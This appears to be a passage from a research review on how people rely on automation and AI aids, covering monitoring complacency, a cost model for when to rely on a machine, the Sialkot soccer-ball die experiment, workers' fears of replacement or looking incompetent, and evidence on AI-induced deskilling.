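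An operator may steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines. If he stops steering, he soon sees the result, but usually nothing happens if he stops looking at the engine display. He therefore gives his attention to the steering and the fuel, and misses the engine faults that the automatic system fails to detect.

Parasuraman and Manzey apply a similar account to automation bias. A doctor whose decision aid gives the wrong answer may have a test result that contradicts it, but she is less likely to catch the error if she only glances at the result. Her inattention is motivated if she glances to save effort, but not if she does so because another patient needs her.

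Parasuraman and Riley linked monitoring to workload, to the automation's reliability and consistency, and to how noticeable the relevant signals are. Designers can change all of these without changing what the operator wants. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people, so workers in any job that depends on it will miss signals, however willing they are.

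*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simple neural network that simulates a human operator and reproduces several findings about people. Its monitoring gets worse under automation, and the effect depends on the complexity of the task and how much the automation's reliability varies. Intermittently returning control to the simulated operator also affects it as it does people. The model doesn't include fear of replacement or boredom, so the pattern can arise without such motives. They may still play a part in people, since different causes can produce the same pattern.

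### When missing a fault is not an error

Some missed faults may not be errors. In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Moray argued that an operator who rarely checks a reliable machine may be checking it exactly as often as he should. He will still miss some faults, so the misses alone don't prove complacency.

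A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that checking a machine takes *k* minutes away from other work, that faults occur at a rate of *r* per hour, and that each fault wastes *L* minutes of work for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the operator checks every *T* hours, an average fault lasts *T*/2 hours before he finds it. His total cost, in minutes per hour, is

*k*/*T* + *rLT*/2

This is lowest when

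*T* = √(2*k*/*rL*)

In this example, a check takes one minute, and a fault wastes 20 minutes of work for each hour it goes unnoticed. The table compares two machines, one a hundred times as reliable as the other. An experimenter counts a fault as missed unless the operator finds it within 15 minutes.

| How often the machine fails | Best interval between checks | Faults the experimenter counts as missed | Cost per 100 hours |
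|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 1 hour | 75% | 200 minutes |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 97.5% | 20 minutes |

The operator of the more reliable machine misses 39 out of every 40 faults even though he is doing the best he can. If he checked it every hour, he would miss fewer, but the total time he loses would rise from 20 minutes to about 101, nearly all of it spent checking a machine that was working. The best checking schedule would be different if an unnoticed fault could kill someone, because *L* would be enormous.

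To establish complacency, then, researchers need to compare how often people check with how often they should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Unlike in the calculation above, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation used a worse monitoring strategy. Moray is right about what counts as proof of complacency, but his argument doesn't seem to excuse those participants.

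Even an operator who wants to check a machine at the best rate may not know what that rate is. Suppose he has worked with the machine for 200 hours and has never seen it fail. The chance of this record is about 82% if the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, and about 51% if it fails once in 300, so he can barely tell the two failure rates apart from experience. Yet the best interval between checks is ten hours in the first case and about five and a half in the second. He could spend months checking little more than half as often as he should, through no fault of his own.

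### The prediction and its weak point

If poor information and limited attention fully explain the errors, accurate and timely information about performance should correct how much people rely on automation. Users need to know how well they perform as well as how well the machine does, since misjudging either can make the worse performer seem better. They also need the information when they can act on it. An alarm might help an operator who is watching another screen when the machine fails, but an error rate in a manual won't. Training courses and explanations of a machine's output may not provide such information, so their failure to correct reliance wouldn't by itself refute the view.

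This view has difficulty explaining why some users know the machine's record and still rely on it too much or too little. Most of Dzindolet's participants, for example, bet on themselves over a far better aid. Dietvorst and colleagues' largest study paid participants the most for a perfect forecast. Among those who thought the model more likely than they were to make one, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. The other 45% of the second group bet on themselves, even though they thought the model more likely to be exactly right.

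Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review further cases in which users' behaviour does not match their trust. Some users report high trust but choose manual control, while others report low trust but rely on a poor machine, particularly under a heavy workload. The second group is easier to explain, because an overloaded operator would do the task badly himself, so a poor machine may well be the better choice.

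The first group may have had even more confidence in themselves than in the machine. A trust rating is also a limited guide to what a person will do. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use in their plant, but Patton reviewed studies of the question and found no strong correlation.

Users may also know the record but doubt that it will continue. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could see the model win 15 times and still expect to overtake it. In the first study, though, participants got no feedback during the paid round, so they had little chance to learn. Their optimism may have been an honest mistake or a flattering belief of the kind Kunda describes.

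Poor information is least able to explain the choices of people who were equally confident in the model and the human. For them *b* equals *g*, so they had no reason to prefer either, and about half should have picked the model. Most picked the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In general, participants chose the model only when they were more confident in it than in the human, so their criterion was higher than their estimate of the human's performance. Most were choosing between the model and their own forecasts, so pride could have raised the criterion. They may also have preferred to be paid for their own work, which is the reason some of Dzindolet's participants gave.

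## The view that users respond sensibly to their own stakes

The best choice for a task may not be the best choice for the person doing it. A worker may know exactly how good a machine is and refuse to use it because relying on it would cut his pay. Another may use a machine he knows is poor because it saves him an hour's work and someone else will have to deal with the mistakes. On the third explanation, much misuse and disuse comes from people like these, who judge the machine correctly and aren't deceiving themselves.

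This view can explain some choices that poor information can't. For example, Dzindolet and colleagues describe some participants who preferred to be paid for their own work even though a better aid would probably have earned them more.

### The rule for a clear-headed user

Suppose a user must either decide a case himself or leave it to a machine, and he knows both the chance *h* that he is right and the chance *m* that the machine is right. He loses *B* if he decides wrongly and *C* if he relies on the machine and it is wrong. *B* and *C* may differ because other people may blame him more or less for a machine's mistake than for his own. Relying on the machine saves him effort worth *E*, but he loses *R* if doing so shows that the machine can do his job.

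If he decides the case himself, his expected loss is (1 − *h*)*B*. If he relies on the machine, it is (1 − *m*)*C* + *R* − *E*. He does better by relying when the second figure is smaller:

(1 − *m*)*C* + *R* − *E* < (1 − *h*)*B*

Solving for *m* gives the rule:

*m* > 1 − [(1 − *h*)*B* + *E* − *R*] / *C*

The right-hand side is his criterion. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time, so *h* is 0.80, and *B* and *C* are both 100. If *E* and *R* are zero, his criterion is also 0.80, which is the task-best criterion. The table shows what happens when his stakes change, and what he does with machines slightly worse and slightly better than he is.

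| Private stakes | Criterion | Machine right 77% of the time | Machine right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = *R* = 0, *B* = *C* = 100 | 0.80 | Refuses | Relies |
| *R* = 10 | 0.90 | Refuses | Refuses (disuse) |
| *E* = 5 | 0.75 | Relies (misuse) | Relies |
| *C* = 50 | 0.60 | Relies (misuse) | Relies |
| *C* = 50 and *R* = 10 | 0.80 | Refuses | Relies |

Ana and Ben could both be clear-headed users of this sort. Ana requires her aid to score 95, which is the right criterion for her if *R* is 15. If she relied on an aid that scores 90, she would lose 25 on average (10 from its errors and 15 from showing what it can do), compared with 20 if she worked alone. Ben accepts any aid that scores above 70, which is right for him if the effort he saves is worth 10.

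Judging users by their results can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. This user has two private stakes that happen to cancel out, so he behaves as if he had none. If his employer promised that nobody would lose a job to the machine, *R* would fall to zero, his criterion would drop to 0.60, and he would start relying on machines that are worse than he is.

If *R* reaches 20, the user gains nothing by relying even on a machine that never fails, so improving the machine can't give him a reason to rely on it. A much smaller *R* has the same effect on someone who suffers little of the harm from mistakes. If *B* and *C* are 10 instead of 100, an *R* of 2 is enough.

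The rule simplifies in several ways. It treats *R* as a loss in every case, but a worker may have nothing left to hide once he has revealed what the machine can do. *R* may also be zero if nobody can see that he used the machine. *C* depends on who assigns blame. Whether a bail judge gains or loses by following a program's advice, for example, may depend on how the public reacts when the advice is wrong.

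### Sensible behaviour without calculation

Nobody works out such a formula before using an autopilot, but people may learn to behave as though they had. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991) analysed an experiment in which five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter alone while typing commands to four other helicopters. None of them used the autopilot as its designers expected, which was to switch it on whenever they typed and fly by hand otherwise. Two used it almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth for reasons unrelated to typing.

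Switching on the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most commands took only 5 to 15 seconds to type. A pilot who was slow to type an urgent command could also lose one of the other helicopters. Kirlik calculated the best way to use the autopilot for various set-up times and penalties for delay. With the largest penalty he tried, switching it on for typing was worthwhile only if set-up took a second or less, but it took about eight. He concluded that at least three of the five may have been using the autopilot appropriately.

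In the rule, a troublesome set-up makes *E* negative. If *E* is −5, for instance, the criterion rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The experiment shows that an observer who overlooks some of the drawbacks of using automation can mistake a sensible refusal for disuse. It doesn't show people putting private interests ahead of the task, because the pilots' delays hurt their score on the task itself.

Kirlik thought that operators adapt to a task gradually, through practice, and he did not present his model as an account of how they think. The journal version, Kirlik (1993), therefore describes the method as a way to predict what a "well-adapted operator" will do.

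People can also respond sensibly to their stakes without knowing much about the machine. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students steer a drill in a simulated mine, which earned them three minerals a second. An alarm signalled when a cart in a hidden window was ready, and sending off a ready cart earned 100 minerals. The alarm had four versions, all equally good at telling ready carts from others. The version that sounded least readily detected 67% of the ready carts and gave false alarms for 3% of the rest, while the one that sounded most readily detected 91% and gave false alarms for 15%.

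The students responded to about 97% of alarms whichever version of the alarm they had. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that they ignored the alarm's errors because those errors had such small consequences. Even if a look at the cart took five seconds, the student would lose only 15 minerals, so looking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a ready cart was above 15%, and every version of the alarm was right more often than not. A computer model that learned only from rewards, with no explicit memory of the alarm's record, reproduced how often the students checked the cart. The students may therefore have made good choices without forming an accurate belief about the alarm. To show that users have judged a machine correctly, researchers need to measure users' beliefs as well as their behavior.

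### The soccer-ball makers of Sialkot

The best evidence that workers sometimes know a technology's value and hide it comes from a field experiment in Sialkot, Pakistan, where 135 firms made soccer balls (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*). Most balls consist of 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which skilled workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Pentagons don't fit together as neatly as hexagons, so cutters using the standard die wasted 20–24% of each sheet they cut into pentagons.

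The research team invented a die that fits the pentagons together more tightly. It raised the yield from about 250 pentagons a sheet to at least 272 and cut a firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins were about 8%. The median firm could expect to recover the cost of switching within 43 days. In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it to them. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked 18 firms why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it.

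The cutters had a reason to be unwilling. The new die slowed them down, and more than 90% of the firms paid them purely by the piece, so they gained nothing by saving leather. In later tests they averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds to cut a sheet, against about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old die. Since each sheet also yielded more pentagons, and pentagons account for roughly a third of the cutting work, these times imply that a cutter's hourly earnings would fall by about 5%. Cutters may have feared a much larger and more lasting loss, because they didn't know how fast they would become with practice. Their employers could easily have made up the difference, since cutters' wages were less than 1% of the cost of a ball, but few changed how they paid.

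In one firm, the owner believed the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter privately told the researchers he could get 10 to 12. When the owner asked him, the cutter again said two to four. He then cut a sheet in front of the owner and got 275 pentagons, and the firm later adopted the die. In terms of the rule, the cutter knew *m* and was protecting himself against *R*.

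He cut that sheet as part of a second experiment, in which Atkin and colleagues tried to change the workers' stakes. In September 2013 they randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They reminded both groups about the die and offered another demonstration. At firms in one group, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered a bonus to one cutter and one printer, whose work the new die also affected slightly. The bonus was about a month's pay ($150 for the cutter and $120 for the printer), which they would earn by showing the owner that they could use the new technique well.

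Each group contained 13 firms that hadn't yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the bonus group had adopted it and none in the other group had, although one did later. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised a firm's chance of using the die by 32 percentage points at first and by 27 points after about a year. A third of the firms in the bonus group declined to take part. At one of them, the cutter said the owner wouldn't pay him for the extra panels and that the bonus wasn't worth "all the tensions in future".

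With so few firms, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the estimate after a year is only weakly significant. The money might also have persuaded owners by covering their costs, but it came to about $320 a firm, and the median firm stood to save $413 every month. The researchers calculated that a subsidy of this size would have raised adoption by no more than about 10 percentage points, provided owners gave the die at least a 5% chance of working as promised. They also explained the conflict of interest to owners in the bonus group, so some owners may have adopted the die because they stopped believing their cutters. That would still mean the cutters' interests had been holding adoption back.

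The response to an earlier die supports this explanation. From 1994, firms in Sialkot began replacing dies that cut one pentagon at a time with dies that cut two, which let cutters work faster and earn more per hour. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they had adopted the new die within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 said their cutters hadn't resisted. Cutters in this trade seem to have resisted a new die when it lowered their pay but not when it raised it.

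Owners took advice from cutters who had an interest in misleading them, but Atkin and colleagues point out that owners and cutters usually want the same thing. Both would welcome a faster die and reject one that was slower and saved no leather. They disagree only about a die that saves leather but slows the work, so an owner who doesn't expect such a die to come along does well to listen to his cutter.

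### From a cutting die to automation

A die doesn't give advice or take over a task. The cutter still does all the cutting, and he doesn't need to trust the die because he can count the pentagons. The results from Sialkot are therefore evidence about what workers tell their employers when a new technology would cost the workers money, and only indirectly about how people rely on machines.

The cutters' jobs weren't at risk either. Atkin and colleagues expected their die to increase demand for skilled cutters slightly, and they contrast it with the better-known historical cases of artisans resisting machines that made their skills obsolete. Cutters accepted the die of 1994 even though it saved labour, which counts against the idea that workers resist labour-saving technology as such. This may not apply to salaried staff, however. A cutter on piece rates earns more per hour when a tool speeds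 him up, whereas a salaried radiologist who reads scans twice as fast may only show that the hospital needs half as many radiologists.

For someone in that position, *R* could be a career, and a bonus of a month's pay would hardly offset it. They could also mislead an employer about automation more easily. The Sialkot cutter's figure did not hold up once he had to cut a sheet in front of the owner, but a doctor who doubts a diagnostic program can point to unusual patients, missing test results or the limits of a trial, and her manager may not be able to tell which objections she believes.

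Khandelwal, one of the researchers, says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that conflicts of interest between workers and owners are common. He adds that firms may have to share the gains from new technologies if they want workers to report truthfully on those technologies. This is a reasonable guess, and according to the paper, research in other industries is needed to find out how far the findings apply.

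### Whether "miscalibration" is the right word

The cutter who privately reported 10 to 12 extra pentagons knew that the die worked, so his trust was well calibrated, however much leather he wasted. His motive led to miscalibrated trust only in his employer, who believed what the cutter told him.

The cutter's trust was still well calibrated even if trust is more than a belief about accuracy. Lee and See tie trust to the goals of the person who trusts, and the cutter's goals included his wages. On that account, he was right to expect little from the die, because it would have lowered his pay.

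Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, use the word "miscalibration" differently. They note that most researchers consider miscalibrated trust purely harmful, and argue that departing from calibrated trust for a while can be useful. For example, two people who keep betraying each other have no reason to trust one another, and they can escape this pattern only if one of them trusts the other anyway. Calibrating trust also takes effort, because it requires working out how trustworthy someone is.

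Collins and Juvina tested this with 44 people. In each of 120 rounds, each participant could divide 40 points between themselves and three partners. The computer controlled all three partners, but half the participants were told that they were playing with other people. A partner who accepted points received four times as many and could send some back. The partners returned three-quarters of what they received for the first 70 rounds and then only a quarter, so participants no longer gained by investing. Collins and Juvina report that participants who needed new sources of trust then invested less in the partners they had trusted and tried to build trust with those they had distrusted.

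However, they measured trust by how many points a participant invested, and investing is a form of reliance. Someone may have quite an accurate opinion of a doubtful partner and still give five points to see what comes back, just as an operator might let an unproven controller run for an hour to learn more about it. On this reading, their argument shows that reliance can sensibly differ from what a user currently expects of a machine, but not that a false expectation is useful.

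It is clearer to keep "miscalibration" for trust that doesn't match the machine's competence, and to describe the cutter's case as disuse caused by a conflict of interest. The word matters because an employer who thinks his staff are miscalibrated will send them on a course, and the cutter had nothing to learn from one. "Disuse" also needs a standard, because refusing the die was bad for the firm and good for the cutter. The task-best criterion provides one without implying that the worker reasoned badly. Calling his choice sensible doesn't excuse it, since a surgeon who refuses a safer machine to protect her income may also be reasoning well while putting her patients at greater risk.

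### Paying for private estimates

Asking workers privately to estimate a machine's score should separate those who hide what they know from those who have talked themselves into doubting the machine. Researchers could improve the test by paying for accurate estimates. A worker who knows that the machine scores 90 would then have a reason to say so, while one who sincerely believes it scores 75 would still say something close to 75.

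The payment has to make it in the worker's interest to report what he believes. In one method, the worker states the chance that the machine will get a randomly chosen case right, and the researcher then draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is higher than the worker's estimate, the worker enters a lottery with that percentage chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, he wins the same prize if the machine gets the case right. Suppose he believes the chance is 90% but says 75%. If the researcher draws 80, the worker gets an 80% chance of winning instead of what he believes is a 90% chance.

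Under this method, small lies carry only a small penalty. With a prize of $100, a worker who understates the machine's score by 15 points loses a little over a dollar on average. If he suspects that his answer might reach his manager, he would gladly pay that to protect his job, so his estimate could stay low even though he knows better. The privacy of the answers therefore matters more than the size of the prize. Researchers might convince participants that their answers are private by collecting them without names, or by having a trade union hold the data.

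Researchers would also need a group whose jobs are safe and who see the same evidence. If the machine scores 90 and both groups privately say 80, the evidence was probably misleading or hard to follow. If the safe group says 89 and the threatened group says 76, both in public and in private, motivated reasoning is the likelier cause. If the threatened group says 76 in public but 89 in private, its members were protecting their interests. A private answer in between, such as 83, would suggest a mixture of the two. Tetlock's results suggest that researchers should announce the payment only after everyone has seen the evidence.

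The Sialkot cutter's case was close to an unplanned version of this test, except that nobody paid him for an accurate estimate. His private estimate was much higher than the one he gave his employer, but still well below the average gain of more than 20 pentagons a sheet. He may have been unusually good with the old die or have underrated the new one even in private. The researchers would have needed his own count with each die to tell which.

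Accurate private estimates would not decide between the two views for someone like Ana, who admits that her aid scores 90 and refuses it anyway. Her belief is undistorted on either view, so the question is why she sets her criterion where she does. Researchers could let her choose in private between her own answers and the aid's on a set of cases. Either choice would take the same effort and earn the same pay for each correct answer, and no one could learn which she had made. That would set *E* and *R* to zero and make *B* equal to *C*. If she had been protecting her interests, her criterion should fall to 80 and she should choose the aid. If she still demanded 95, her private stakes at work could not be the reason.

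## Whether fear of replacement or lost skill raises the criterion

A worker can fear a machine and still use it whenever it does the job better than she does, so a survey that finds widespread fear doesn't show that fear causes disuse. To show that, researchers need evidence that fear makes people demand more of a machine. There is good evidence that the fear of looking incompetent does this, but much less that the fear of losing a job or a skill does.

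### Losing the job

Few Danish workers said fear of redundancy kept them from using ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed about 18,000 people in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. Respondents thought ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks, yet many had no plans to use it even for those. When asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% cited fear of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology, the least common reasons.

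The low figure is mainly evidence against the idea that many workers knowingly avoid ChatGPT to protect their jobs. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because a worker who hasn't noticed that fear has shaped her judgement would give some other reason, and "I need training" is a respectable one. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some workers who say they need training are partly just reluctant to try the tool, since people who had tried it were 28% less likely to give that reason. But people can be reluctant to try new software without fearing for their jobs.

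The workers' estimates are harder to explain by motivated reasoning. Workers who didn't want ChatGPT to be useful should have given low estimates of the time it could save, and these workers didn't. They did expect to gain a little less than the typical worker in their occupation (32% of tasks against 37%), mainly citing their own expertise and worries about errors. They may have been flattering themselves, or they may have been right, since earlier research found that ChatGPT helps less expert workers most. The estimates were also about speed, and a worker can admit that a program is fast and still set an unreasonable standard for the quality of its writing.

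Customer service representatives were an exception and did avoid ChatGPT because they feared being replaced or becoming dependent on it. If they were right that their jobs were more exposed than those of lawyers or teachers, then fear kept people from using the tool where that fear was most justified. The survey can't show whether these workers had raised their criterion without noticing or were deliberately protecting themselves.

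Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment within the survey. They showed a random group of workers experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own job tasks. The workers revised their estimates, and the change was still there two weeks later, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. They may have been refusing an aid they knew was good, as Ana does, but workers would behave the same way if their employer banned ChatGPT or they didn't know how to use it. The information also closed only about 15% of the gap between the workers' estimates and the experts', so a large change in behaviour was unlikely. And the experiment changed what workers believed about the tool, not how secure their jobs were, so it didn't test the effect of insecurity.

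The survey took place about a year after ChatGPT's release. AI systems can now do far more of these workers' jobs, and fear of redundancy may be more common than it was.

Fear could also make people use AI more. A worker who expects her employer to lay off whoever gets the least out of AI has a reason to use it even for tasks she would do better herself. In the rule for a clear-headed user, relying on the machine protects her job instead of endangering it, so *R* is negative and her criterion falls. Asking people why they *don't* use ChatGPT would not detect this effect. The Sialkot cutters resisted a die that lowered their pay but welcomed one that saved labour and raised their pay, which also suggests that the direction of the effect depends on what a technology does to the particular worker.

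The evidence that fear for one's job raises the criterion is weak at present. Some people have the fear, and some say they avoid AI because of it, but the Danish data don't show how competent AI would have to be for them to accept it.

### Looking incompetent

The evidence is much better for the fear of looking incompetent. In July 2025, Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". For each of 50 photographs, workers chose a category and then saw an AI's answer. If the answers differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's. Almog told all the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. Without the AI, workers in the control group were right 55% of the time.

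Workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay. In the control group, the specialist would see only how many final answers were right. The other two-thirds of workers learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

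The specialist therefore had no obvious reason to mind if someone relied on the AI, but the workers behaved as though switching would count against them. When switching was visible, they switched on 26.2% of photographs instead of 30.5%. On photographs where they and the AI disagreed, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

Almog's explanation is a shift in the criterion. Let *p* be the chance, as the worker sees it, that her first answer is right, and κ the chance that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever κ is at least *p*. If she expects to lose marks for switching, she should switch only when

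κ ≥ *p* + λ

where λ is the expected penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. Her criterion for that photograph is *p* + λ. If she is 70% sure of her answer and λ is 0.2, she will refuse an AI that is right 85% of the time because she requires 90%. λ plays the same part here as *R* did in the rule for a clear-headed user. Both groups had the same information about the AI, and Almog assigned them at random, so a difference in perceived competence is an unlikely explanation.

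The workers may instead have become surer of themselves. Those whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, although the evidence for this difference is weak. The extra time didn't make them more accurate, but it may have made them more confident, which would raise *p* rather than λ. Almog's six main outcomes cover switching, accuracy and time, but not confidence.

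The size of the loss also suggests that the workers didn't apply the rule very well. A worker following it would refuse the AI's answer only where her own was nearly as good, so each refusal would reduce her accuracy only slightly. Over 50 photographs, workers whose switching was visible switched about 2.2 fewer times than the control group and got about 1.4 more answers wrong, a loss of more than 0.6 of a correct answer for each switch they gave up. Almog found that cancelling the same share of the control group's switches at random would have reduced that group's gains from the AI by almost exactly as much.

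Hiding their reliance on the AI seems to have been a mistake even for workers who cared only about their scores. Almog later asked rehired workers to score other people's results, with their own pay depending partly on their matched partner's accuracy. These scorers marked people down for using the AI, treating three switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. By that measure, switching 2.2 fewer times would make up for only about three-quarters of a wrong answer, or about half of the accuracy the original workers lost by switching less. If the specialist scored people the same way, those workers lowered their own scores by hiding their reliance. They were responding to a private stake, as the third explanation says, but they seem to have misjudged it.

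Workers may have feared that relying on the AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their own judgement. Almog let each worker choose one sentence for the public feedback on their Upwork profile, which could praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the control group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of workers who expected the feedback to show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Almog had warned the latter group that heavy use might worry future employers, which partly suggested the fear to them, but hadn't told them which trait employers would doubt.

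Half of the workers whose switching was visible were also told that the specialist already knew of their strong record on Upwork. They switched no more often than the other half. Some later said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had used the AI less to try to meet those expectations.

### Whether colleagues do think less of people who use AI

Workers may be right to hide their use of AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested this in four experiments with more than 4,400 people in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (described in Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). In the first experiment, people who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to find them lazier, less competent and more replaceable than if they had used an ordinary dashboard. The fear of looking incompetent therefore overlaps with the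 fear of losing one's job.

In the second experiment, participants read short descriptions of employees and did judge those who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got help from a colleague or no help at all. An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), offers the explanation that AI reduces the effort and ability a good result requires, so observers can no longer tell from the result how much of either the employee has. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical.

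The penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. In Reif and colleagues' third experiment, participants acted as managers and earned more if they hired someone who performed well. Managers who never used AI tended to avoid candidates who used it daily, but managers who used it often preferred them. In the fourth experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was clearly suited to AI, such as writing personalised emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it. All of these participants judged strangers from a few lines of text. A manager who has worked with someone for ten years may care much less about which tools they use.

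The penalty may also fade as more people use AI. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once AI tools are standard, colleagues learn little from knowing who uses them. If employers go further and reward people for using AI, λ becomes negative, and Almog's model predicts that workers will accept the AI's answer even when their own is more likely to be right. The wish to look competent could therefore cause misuse of AI as well as disuse.

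### Feeling incompetent

People may want to avoid looking incompetent even when it wouldn't cost them money. In a companion study using the same task, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog ensured that other people's opinions had no effect on pay. Participants still followed the AI less when others could see whether they did, which reduced their chances of a bonus. Minority participants reacted more strongly than white participants, a difference that did not appear in the Upwork experiment. The study rules out career worries as the whole explanation, but the effect it measures is still a response to being observed.

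Pride should affect workers' choices in private as well. Nobody would see how often workers in the Upwork control group switched to the AI's answer, yet their final accuracy was 79.1%, about six points below what they would have scored by accepting every answer the AI gave. This shortfall is more than twice as large as the effect of visibility. Pride might explain part of it, but so might honest overconfidence, or the accurate warning that the AI could miss photographs that look easy to people, which gave workers a reason to trust their own judgment. About a quarter of the control group did better than the AI alone, so keeping one's own answer was sometimes the right choice.

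There is a fairly strong case that fear of looking incompetent raises the criterion, although much of the evidence comes from one task and one researcher. The case that people raise it to spare their own feelings is much weaker.

### Whether the standard moves as machines improve

Improving a machine won't end disuse if people raise their criterion as it improves. An experiment on what people consider essential to being human might seem to show that they do. Santoro and Monin, in *The AI Effect* (2023), first sorted human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as logic and language, and those they thought it lacked, such as humour, beliefs and personality. Stanford GSB describes the main test, in which about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher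 ratings to the attributes AI was thought to lack.

A threatened worker could similarly stress what a program can't do, such as reassuring patients. But Santoro and Monin measured ideas about human nature, and a person can think humour essential to being human without requiring it of a program that reads scans. Their participants also didn't downgrade logic or language, though people trying to belittle what machines can do might be expected to. They may not have felt threatened at all, since someone who has just read about clever machines may take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets us apart from machines" and answer dispassionately. The participants read about AI before ChatGPT made it familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way.

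Researchers could test this more directly by asking workers how much weight they give each part of their job when deciding whether to rely on a program, both before and after they learn which parts it does well. If the weights shifted towards the parts the program did worst, and shifted more among people whose jobs were at risk, that would be evidence that the criterion had moved. Santoro and Monin's result makes such a shift plausible but is not evidence that it happens.

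### Losing skill

People worry that AI will erode their skills. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, cite a survey in which orthopaedic surgeons and trainees named overreliance and weaker independent judgement among their important concerns. Whether this worry is justified matters more than it did for the other fears, because a worker who is right about it has a reason to do some work by hand for the sake of the task, not only for her private interests.

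The most direct evidence from experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

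That is a fall of about a fifth, which is a lot for three months. But the researchers did not assign AI at random, so the patients examined without it after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. If doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the rate among the rest would fall even if no doctor had lost skill. Seasonal changes or other trends at the centres could also have contributed.

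A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
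|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Norwegian trial is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. A decline in their ability to spot very small growths would not show up in a count of larger ones. The Norwegian doctors had also gone back to working entirely without AI and had months to recover, while the Polish doctors worked in clinics that routinely used AI. The Polish doctors may have become used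 to waiting for the marks on the screen, a habit that could disappear soon after the AI was removed.

The evidence is firmer for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave some developers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with the assistant understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. According to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter on software engineering, the experiment had 26 people in each group, and those with AI scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz. They finished the task in about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

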